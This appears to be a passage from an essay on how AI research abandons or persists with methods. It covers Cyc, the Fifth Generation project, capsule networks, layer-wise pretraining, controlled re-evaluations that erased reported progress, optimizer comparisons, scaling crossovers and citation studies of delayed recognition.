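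*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what the team entered, such as that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Most such statements have exceptions (a surgeon can see a heart), so Cyc treats each one as true by default and only within a stated context, and it weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" can both stay in the system because they belong to different contexts.

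The 1985 plan was unusual in stating what would count as failure. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and Lenat and his colleagues guessed that the rate would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If they could not encode one example of each of the 400 kinds of article within a few years, it would be time to "rethink the entire project". They seem never to have published how the number of new entries per article changed, and they abandoned the goal of 400 articles without comment.

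The other published figures come from Lenat for 1995 and Stanford Magazine for 2002. For the last row, *Douglas B. Lenat*, a notice on a research mailing list, gives 25 million rules. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's archival study, which puts the total at 30 million assertions and $200 million.

| | Assertions | Person-years | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | – |
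| 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
| 2023 | 25–30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

The costs are uncertain, since Cycorp, which took over the project in the mid-1990s, says that $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade alone. If the figures are right, each assertion cost $40 up to 2002 and about $5 after that. Better tools and easier material could explain this improvement. If Cyc had started to learn by itself, the cost should have fallen to almost nothing. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes engineers still typing in changes, which a central server then added to the knowledge base every night.

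An early warning came in 1994, when Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned Cyc and found that it contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that people die without food. Lenat had expected Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 he wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Cyc still wasn't learning on its own when he said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that it was essentially done.

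The strongest evidence against Lenat's theory came from outside the project. His 1995 article gave two sentences in which police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Lenat argued that statistics could not settle who "they" were, and that a program needed common sense first. By 2019 a neural language model that had learned from ordinary text, without anyone entering a million axioms for it, was answering about 90% of a standard set of such questions correctly. Cycorp never published a score on a public benchmark of this kind.

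The work continued because the consortium's members paid for the first decade and customers paid after that, with US government agencies supplying about half the revenue by 2005. Wood remarks in *The Cost of Common Sense* that most venture capitalists would have written off their investment long before, and presents Cycorp's survival as a lesson in managing long-term research. But the customers were mostly buying ways to search and combine databases. They could be satisfied with that even if Cyc never learned anything by itself, so their payments were not evidence for Lenat's theory. The payments also spared Cycorp the pressure that had put the expert-system vendors out of business.

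Lenat has distinguished defenders. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits him with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he admits he never managed to use it. Two hundred million dollars over forty years was also cheap for a test of such a large idea. The rest of the field largely stayed away. Nils Nilsson, who had moved from neural networks to symbolic AI in the 1960s, told Stanford Magazine in 2002 that he knew of nobody else trying to master all of common sense. It would be unfair to blame the field for all of the persistence, since it was mostly one company's.

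Cyc's secrecy is harder to defend, because it meant other researchers learned much less from the project's failure than they should have from an experiment of that size. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that being a closed system may also be why Cyc had little influence.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed the American companies, from 1982 to 1992. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That cost is roughly twice the estimated total for Cyc's entire history.

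The engineers set out to build computers whose basic operation was logical inference. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts ("Hanako is Taro's parent") and rules ("a parent's parent is a grandparent"), and the computer chains these together to answer questions. Many of the chains are independent, so the engineers planned to divide them among hundreds of processors. They aimed for at least 100 million inferences a second.

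The FGCS project's hardware and software worked. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both, and for the enormous gains from running in parallel. But ordinary processors were improving so quickly that by the late 1980s a standard workstation could run logic programs well enough for most purposes, and few people wanted a special machine. The hoped-for applications, such as conversation in everyday language, also needed far more than fast inference.

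The project failed at the first of its stated aims, which was to build integrated systems for "the major computer applications of the next decade". Shapiro (1992) quoted that aim from a report from ten years earlier, which also listed original research and Japan's prestige. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, are therefore partly right to reply that commercial success was never the goal, and that the ministry was funding basic research for the international community.

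The project had a ten-year plan and a single government funder, so nobody had much reason to stop it halfway. But the plan had an end date, and the project closed in 1995 after a short follow-on phase. If the case against special machines was clear by about 1988, the project ran at most about seven years too long. Its influence abroad may have cost more, because the US Defense Department started a large AI programme partly in response. Governments were to some extent reacting to each other's spending, which was weak evidence of whether the approach worked.

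### What has come back

Symbolic methods are now important alongside neural networks in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, pairs a neural network that proposes proof steps with Lean's proof checker, which rejects invalid steps.

Calling this the revival of symbolic AI would be an exaggeration. Researchers had worked on proof checkers continuously since the 1970s. A neural network now chooses the steps, which is the hard part, whereas the founders of symbolic AI expected hand-written rules to do it.

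Writing formal knowledge by hand, as Cyc's developers did, has worked surprisingly well in mathematics, though. Lean's main library contains more than 200,000 theorems, and volunteers wrote most of it by hand. This worked because mathematical definitions are exact and the checker can verify each new entry. Commonsense claims, such as that people usually see each other's noses, can't be verified that way.

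Outside mathematics, researchers mostly want to keep Cyc's goal and change its method. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposes joining language models to a reasoning system like Cyc, whose conclusions a person can trace step by step. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) calls for an open framework of knowledge modules. Sowa has long preferred to derive knowledge automatically from existing sources, and now uses language models to help (*Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, 2026). Some of these approaches may work, but their success would not show that entering common sense by hand was the right method.

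### Capsule networks, a disputed exit

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a working capsule network in 2017. Hinton objected that ordinary convolutional networks discard information about where the parts of an object are. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that some part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt.

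Each capsule predicts the vector of every larger object it might belong to. For example, capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict where the face should be, and if their predictions agree, there is probably a face. The network averages the predictions for each object, gives more weight to those that agree with the average, and repeats this a few times.

The capsule network did very well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%, and it could separate two digits printed on top of each other. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4%. Many groups tried to scale it up, but none made it competitive on large collections of photographs.

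In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google blamed standard software for the poor performance of their capsule model. The model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a comparable convolutional network, but it was much slower and ran out of memory sooner because the software had fast routines only for popular operations. Hooker later used this as an example of the hardware lottery.

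Other researchers found faults in the design. In 2019 Inyoung Paik, Taeyeong Kwak and Injung Kim tested five ways of weighting the predictions, and often got worse results than with equal or random weights. In 2023 Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues found that many capsules stop receiving a useful error signal during training, and that the network does not form the hierarchy of parts and wholes it was designed to build.

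The slow software probably did discourage people, and capsule networks never received the years of engineering that convolutional networks did. But slow software does not explain why random weights did better in small experiments, where speed was not a serious obstacle. The evidence so far suggests that researchers were right to leave this design. Hinton himself dropped the method, and in 2021 he sketched a different way to reach the same goal of representing parts and wholes.

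### Pretraining one layer at a time

Hinton also led one of the field's quickest exits, from the layer-by-layer pretraining that he and his colleagues had introduced in 2006 to work around the fading error signal.

They used the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. A program trains one on images by repeating the following steps.

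1. Set the visible units to an image and switch each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image, then compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Change the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j by η(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction), where the brackets mean how often the two units are on together.

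If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the images but only 40% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.2 times the learning rate, which makes later reconstructions more faithful. The hidden units' outputs then become the training data for a second machine, and so on. This layer-by-layer training needs no error signal from the top. Finally, backpropagation adjusts the whole stack using labelled examples.

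Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported an error rate of 1.2% on handwritten digits with pretraining, against 1.6% for a similar network with random starting weights and 1.4% for a support vector machine. None of the three had any built-in knowledge of images. For a few years, pretraining was the normal way to train a deep network.

Simpler remedies than pretraining soon appeared. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed how to set the size of the random starting weights so that signals neither shrank nor grew much from layer to layer. In the same year a Swiss group reached 0.35% error on the handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, a graphics card and many distorted copies of the training images. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks of units with a slope of 1 for positive inputs gained nothing from pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. In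 2012 AlexNet's creators wrote that they had left out pretraining to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

Layer-by-layer pretraining had largely disappeared from image recognition by about 2013, two or three years after the first good substitutes arrived. Bengio's group had done much to promote it and also published some of the best evidence against it. No leading model has brought the method back, even though computers have become far more powerful. Pretraining in language models is a different method that trains all the layers together to predict text. Layer-by-layer pretraining was still worthwhile, because it persuaded people that deep networks could be trained at all.

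Researchers dropped some smaller ideas even faster. AlexNet included a step that reduced a unit's output when its neighbours' outputs were large. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford trained networks with and without it on ImageNet, found no benefit, and left it out. Most later designers left it out too. Machine learning researchers have probably dropped hundreds of small ideas like this, and they seldom write more than a sentence about each.

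### Slow exits and fast ones

The dates below are approximate, and five cases picked by hand can't establish a rule, but the contrast is large.

| Direction | Taken up | Strong evidence against it | Largely dropped | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems as a route to general AI | about 1980 | 1983–87 | about 1990 | savings for customers |
| Fifth Generation machines | 1982 | late 1980s | 1992–95 | the project's own speed target |
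| Cyc | 1984 | 1994–95 | still active in 2025 | none |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2019 | early 2020s | image benchmarks |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 2006 | 2010–11 | about 2013 | image and speech benchmarks |

Shared benchmarks clearly helped. Anyone could train a network with and without pretraining and compare the scores, whereas Pratt had to ask Lenat for a demonstration. The difficulty of switching probably mattered as much. A researcher who gave up restricted Boltzmann machines changed a few lines of code and kept working on deep networks. Lenat would have had to give up his company and the main idea of his career.

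Lenat's theory was also unusually hard to refute from inside the project. According to the theory, learning would start once Cyc held enough knowledge, but it didn't specify how much was enough, so the team could take any disappointing result as a sign that it needed to enter more. The theory behind pretraining was easier to test because it predicted an immediate drop in the error rate.

Dependence on one funder is a weaker explanation, since the Fifth Generation had a single funder and closed nearly on schedule, while Cyc outlived its original backers by finding many customers. Cyc kept going because it had a determined founder whose income didn't depend on the main idea being right. Long-term Canadian funding had sustained neural network research in a similar way. In 2005, a funder who cut off every group that couldn't clearly beat its rivals on a benchmark would have ended Cyc, and quite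 possibly Hinton's programme.

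## Controlled re-evaluations of old and new methods

Layer-by-layer pretraining faded quickly, partly because fair comparisons were easy to run. Many published comparisons are less fair, because the people who propose a new method usually also run the older one and have more reason to get good results from their own. When several controlled re-evaluations since 2017 gave old and new methods the same data, computing power and effort, much of the progress reported over several years vanished.

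### How false progress arises

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. A bad choice can make a good method perform badly. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and it is weak if nobody has tuned its hyperparameters properly.

In 2019, Google researchers introduced LAMB, an optimizer (a rule for changing a model's weights) meant for training on very large batches of examples. They reported that it beat Adam, the usual optimizer, at training the language model BERT. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) found that carefully tuned Adam did better, with a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.277 against LAMB's 1.342.

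Noise can produce false progress even with a well-tuned baseline. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, all exactly as good as the baseline, and scores vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will appear, on average, about 0.9 points better than a baseline run once. With 100 variants, the false gain would be about 1.25 points. Giving the baseline the same number of tries removes the bias, because luck then raises both best scores equally on average.

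Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, where they study it in prompt tuning for language models. They found that scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to pick it was sometimes misleading enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. Their remedy is to pick the prompt using one part of the questions, score it on another, and repeat this many times.

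### Language models in 2017

By 2017 researchers had proposed many replacements for the LSTM, and each new design seemed to beat the last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested the LSTM against two leading rivals in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). One was the recurrent highway network, which does several steps of processing for each word. The other was a design that a program had found by searching thousands of candidates.

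They gave all three the same number of weights and let an automatic tuner choose the settings. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones.

| Network with roughly 25 million weights | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
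|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved most, probably because the inventors of the other two had already tuned them well. Retraining with different random seeds changed the scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues judged that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to trust. The LSTM's lead was at least that large. They also measured the winner's curse directly by rerunning the settings the tuner had chosen. The chosen models had scored about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. This is less than in the example of 20 equal variants, presumably because the settings differed in real quality as well as luck.

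The study was weaker on its third dataset, which consisted of Wikipedia text. The team trained its models for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had, and none matched the inventors' best published score.

Melis returned to recurrent designs in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022), after most language researchers had moved on to the transformer. An LSTM variant with 96 million weights had scored 1.122 bits per character on the Wikipedia text in 2019, and a changed training setup lowered this to 1.072. A transformer with 88 million weights scored 1.03 in Merity's 2019 comparison, so better training alone closed more than half the gap. The result of even a careful re-evaluation therefore depends on how well people know how to train the method at the time.

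### Recommender systems

A recommender system suggests films, products or articles based on people's past choices. The classic approach, the nearest-neighbour method, finds users with similar histories and recommends what they liked. After 2015, papers using neural networks came to dominate the field's leading conferences.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 such papers from four conferences. They asked the researchers for any missing code or data, waited 30 days for a reply, and could reproduce 7 of the 18. They added simple older methods to each experiment and tried 35 settings for each method. In 6 of the 7 cases, the simple methods often did better than the neural network. The seventh network beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

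One of the 7 papers had proposed a network with a memory component and tested it on three datasets. A method's score was the share of users for whom a held-back item appeared among its top five suggestions. On a dataset of scientific articles, the network scored 80.7% and the nearest-neighbour method 82.1%. On a dataset of product reviews, the network scored 42%, while recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the original paper had not tried, scored 54%.

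Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also explain how weak baselines spread. If the first neural method beats only a badly tuned older method, and later papers compare their networks only with earlier networks, each paper can report a real improvement over the last even if none of the networks beats the older method when it is well tuned. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

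The main conference on recommender systems added a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. The track grew from 2 papers in its first year to 22 in 2025 (Said and Bellogín, 2026, *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*). Its most cited paper, by Steffen Rendle and colleagues, found that well-tuned matrix factorization, an older technique, beat a popular neural replacement. But the track's papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and methods as the rest of the field.

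Everyday practice has changed less. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) covers a newer family of neural methods that try to infer what a user is looking for. Older methods were still competitive with them. None of the papers examined had shared the code for its baselines, so outsiders could not check the baseline results, which are the easiest part of a comparison to get wrong.

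### Metric learning and transformer modifications

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, so that a program can find other pictures of the same bird or car. Papers from the late 2010s often reported more than twice the accuracy of methods a decade older. In 2020 Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim published *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, which found that many of these papers had compared a new training objective on a stronger network with an old objective on a weaker one. Many had also used the test images to decide when to stop training, which is another way of selecting results that are good partly by chance.

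Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with every objective, tuned each objective with 50 rounds of automatic search on separate validation data, and averaged the results of ten runs. They found that improvements over time were "marginal at best". The contrastive loss, an objective from 2006, did about as well as those from 2019. Closely related losses soon became important elsewhere, for example in CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model that matches images with captions.

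A year later, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google asked the same question about the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Researchers had proposed hundreds of changes to the 2017 design, yet most practitioners still used something close to the original. The team put dozens of the changes into one code base, trained each version on the same text, and tested them on the same language tasks. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Many of those that helped were either small or had been developed in the same code base.

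This study's results predicted later practice well. Three of the changes that helped are now common in large models: a multiplicative unit inside each layer, a simpler way of rescaling signals, and the mixture of experts, which sends each word through only part of the network. But Narang and colleagues mostly kept the original transformer's settings, reasoning that a useful change should work without retuning. Some rejected changes might have done better with their own settings.

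### Graph learning in 2026

Re-evaluation by hand covers a few dozen papers at most. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from the results tables of 885 papers. The papers were about networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or web pages joined by links. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than one already on record for the same method.

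The figure is less serious than it sounds because the collection has about 31 results per paper. If each result had an independent 3.5% chance of falling short, two thirds of papers would have at least one that did. Slight differences in test procedures may also explain some of the apparent shortfalls, and the analysis does not correct for the large number of comparisons.

The size of the shortfalls is more worrying. In 38.5% of cases, using the method's best recorded score would have closed at least half of its gap to the best result on that dataset. In 57.3% of the papers that use Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, every graph method scores below a score recorded for a plain network that ignores the links. Those papers can't be showing progress in learning from graphs. Of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five tracked groups of datasets, 42.4% still used the group that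 includes Cornell.

Weak baselines were rarer on a newer set of benchmarks whose maintainers update a public leaderboard by hand. Ritzert suggests this is because researchers can easily look up the best score. That seems plausible, and if it is right, part of the problem would take little effort to fix.

### Ten years of challengers to AdamW

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It has been the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade, although many papers have reported replacements that train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

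Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten challengers to the AdamW optimizer on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They found that a widely copied AdamW recipe used a poor learning rate. Correcting it made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the challengers. The best settings also differed between optimizers. One challenger worked best when it shrank the weights about six times as strongly as AdamW did, so using the same settings for both would have been unfair to one of them.

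No other optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The leading ones included Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a single matrix and evens out the strength of the update in different directions. At 1.2 billion weights, they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and a curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the decline. A full search of settings for a large model takes too much computation, so researchers tune a small one and scale the settings up by a formula. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast up to 1.4 billion weights with the formulas they consider right, but its advantage quickly vanished with the wrong ones. They add that such disputes are hard to settle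 because loss falls so slowly with extra computation that a 2% error in the loss can mean a 40% error in the estimated saving.

A third re-test, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, ranked two other challengers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to its smaller batches. Three careful teams, all trying to be fair, each reached a different conclusion in the same year.

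Meanwhile, Moonshot AI had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, and DeepSeek had adopted it for V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This counts against the prediction that Muon would lose its value at 7 billion weights. It doesn't prove that Muon was faster at a trillion weights, since companies seldom train such a large model twice to compare.

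Part of Wen's group then reduced the decline by holding the overall size of the weights and of each update constant instead of shrinking the weights (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). With this change, Muon needed about 20–30% less data than the usual versions on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Which optimizer wins can still depend on what the test holds equal. When both had the same training time in the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon led on images and AdamW led on language, partly because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time.

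The re-tests correctly showed that most of the claimed twofold gains came from weak baselines. They were much less reliable about the modest gain that remained, and a reader who dropped Muon in September 2025 because of the first re-test would probably have made a mistake.

### When a fair small test picks the wrong method

Muon's advantage seemed to shrink with model size. The opposite pattern is more dangerous for a new idea, because a method that improves faster with scale than existing methods can still lose to them in every experiment its inventors can afford.

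Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the LSTM and the transformer improve with computation. They trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 to 29 million weights, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss closely followed these curves, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

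LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's curve starts higher because its first number is larger, but falls faster because its exponent is larger. The curves cross near 10¹³ operations, which is an extrapolation because the fitted data begin at 10¹⁶. The last column of the table adds an invented handicap that makes the transformer's remaining loss 30% higher at every size, as poor settings or immature software might.

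| Training operations | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer with 30% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 6.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 10¹³ | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The handicap raises the compute at which the transformer overtakes the LSTM from 10¹³ to about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a factor of more than 20,000. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ operations would find the LSTM ahead by 3.4 to 3.6, and running more random seeds would only make it more confident in that result. The handicapped transformer would still win clearly at 10¹⁹ operations.

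Without the handicap, a small test would have shown that the transformer was better but greatly understated its advantage. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the same loss in the smaller experiments, and about 29 times as much in the larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have needed 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets.

The 1998 comparison of convolutional networks and support vector machines on handwritten digits was fair but misleading. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is, as they did with MiniMax's hybrid of linear and full attention.

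The benefit of most changes doesn't grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from their transformer all at once, the scaling exponent barely moved, from 0.093 to 0.089. A small test of such changes gives about the right answer for models of any size, which helps explain why Narang and colleagues' verdicts held up. But these changes also matter less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a 2023 model needed about 3,360 times less computation than an LSTM of equal quality, and that a factor of about 1,300 came from two changes whose benefit does grow with scale. These were the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Small, fair tests are therefore right about most ideas, but they are least reliable for the few that matter most.

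Researchers can test both methods at several sizes and extend the curves, but small errors in the slopes quickly become large errors in the predictions. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the factor of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860. The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the transformer's because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and, as with nearly every abandoned method, very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

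### What nobody reruns

The re-evaluations are strong evidence that part of a field can publish for years without improving on its existing methods, but weaker evidence that the direction was a dead end. The recommender papers used public datasets that are tiny by commercial standards, and large companies with far more data have used neural recommenders for years. Neural networks may well have been worth pursuing for recommendation even though most of the papers made no measurable improvement.

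These studies also don't show how common the problem is. Researchers are more likely to re-evaluate an area when they already suspect something is wrong, and a finding that nothing has improved since 2006 makes a more interesting paper than confirmation that the latest method works.

These studies provide even less evidence about mistaken abandonment, because none of them revived an idea that the field had forgotten. The old methods that did well were the LSTM, nearest neighbours, matrix factorization, the contrastive loss and AdamW. All were famous and most were still in everyday use, which is why researchers thought to include them.

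AI agents might change this by making reruns cheaper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Each paper came with one result to reproduce, a standard for how close the agent had to get, and a limit on computing time. A separate language model then used the logs to check that the agent had really run the experiment.

| What the paper's researchers released | Share of 687 papers checked | Best agent's success rate |
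|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on material that was unavailable. These success rates reflect the agents' limits more than the papers' reproducibility. Each agent had one try per paper, failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, and none of the agents ran on the strongest models of 2026. In an earlier effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

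Reproducing a paper's results is also easier than re-evaluating its method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced the memory network paper's results on all three datasets, but its conclusion was still wrong because its baselines were weak. To re-evaluate a method, an agent would also have to tune the baselines.

The agents did worst where no code existed, and methods abandoned decades ago usually have none. If an agent reimplements such a method from its description and gets a poor score, it will be hard to tell whether the idea or the reimplementation was bad.

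## Citation and career data

When researchers abandon a method, they start publishing on something else and its papers stop attracting citations. Databases record these changes for millions of papers and thousands of careers, so they cover abandoned methods that nobody has rerun, although they measure attention rather than quality.

### Papers that wake up late

A sleeping beauty is a paper that attracts few citations for years and then suddenly attracts a great many. Early studies counted them by setting thresholds, such as ten quiet years, so the counts depended heavily on the thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that works for any paper, the beauty coefficient B. It starts from a straight line between the paper's citations in its year of publication and its citations in its best year, and adds up how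 far the paper fell below that line in between:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = p

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication, p is the year in which it received the most, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₚ − c₀) × t/p is the height of the line. Because the formula divides by cₜ, even a few early citations lower the score considerably. The table shows the calculation for an invented paper with ten years of citations.

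| Years since publication | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 34. The paper's awakening year is year 7, when its citation count is farthest below the line. A paper would score 0 if its citations grew by the same number every year or peaked in its first year.

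Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers from more than a century of science, and the top 1% scored 33.21 or higher. The invented paper would just qualify, with only 35 citations in all. One more citation in year 5 would lower its score to 29, which is below the cutoff. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the field overlooked something important.

The scores form a continuous range from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, so there is no natural cutoff for counting sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Glänzel and Garfield had earlier concluded, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), that it is exceptional and that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

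*Better Late Than Never?*, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, followed about 450,000 papers published in 1980 until 2000. Sixty of them, or 1.3 in every 10,000, had at most one citation in their first three years but later reached at least 50 citations and ten times the average for their journal. When the limit was instead two citations in the first five years, 16 papers qualified. Of the papers still uncited at the end of 1984, 0.3% later received more than 15 citations, compared with 25% of all papers.

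These figures show that a neglected paper will probably stay neglected. They are weaker evidence that important papers get noticed quickly, because most of the 450,000 papers were never going to be important. If 1% eventually became highly cited, for example, the 60 late ones would be 1.3% of that group, a hundred times the published rate. The study also stopped after 20 years. Each of the 15 papers with the highest scores in Ke and colleagues' data went largely unnoticed for more than 45 years, so a 20-year study would have counted all of them as permanently forgotten.

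Van Raan found in earlier work that the longer a paper had gone with very few citations, the less likely it was to be cited often later, and that this chance fell rapidly. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) restates the finding, and its new counts for physics illustrate it. Among papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for five years, about 12 in 10,000 averaged at least five a year over the next decade. Among papers with ten years of such low citation, fewer than 4 in 10,000 did. The decline could mean that good ideas get harder to find as they age, or that the good ones are found first, leaving the bad ones.

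Van Raan found 367 sleeping beauties among 1,155,532 engineering and computer science papers that had slept for ten years, or about 3 in 10,000. Machine learning is a small part of that category, which van Raan defined by journals, whereas machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The figure is therefore at best a rough guide to how often they rediscover their field's old papers.

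A paper can also draw few citations while its idea is in daily use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few. By Ke and colleagues' measure, its citations took off only in 2002, though statisticians had already been using the technique for decades without citing Pearson.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other people cited the essay only 10 times in 25 years. In 2004 van Raan revived the subject under the name "sleeping beauties" without citing Garfield's essay, much as David Rumelhart and his colleagues had revived backpropagation without having heard of Paul Werbos. Citation counts can miss this kind of revival because researchers reinvent the idea without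 citing the original paper.

When papers gain recognition after long neglect, it often comes from other fields. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. The history of neural networks fits this pattern, since graphics cards and large collections of web photographs both came from people who were not trying to revive the method.

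### Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work

After AlexNet, researchers with years of experience in other methods had to decide how far to move to deep learning. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these people's papers at the two conferences up to 2022.

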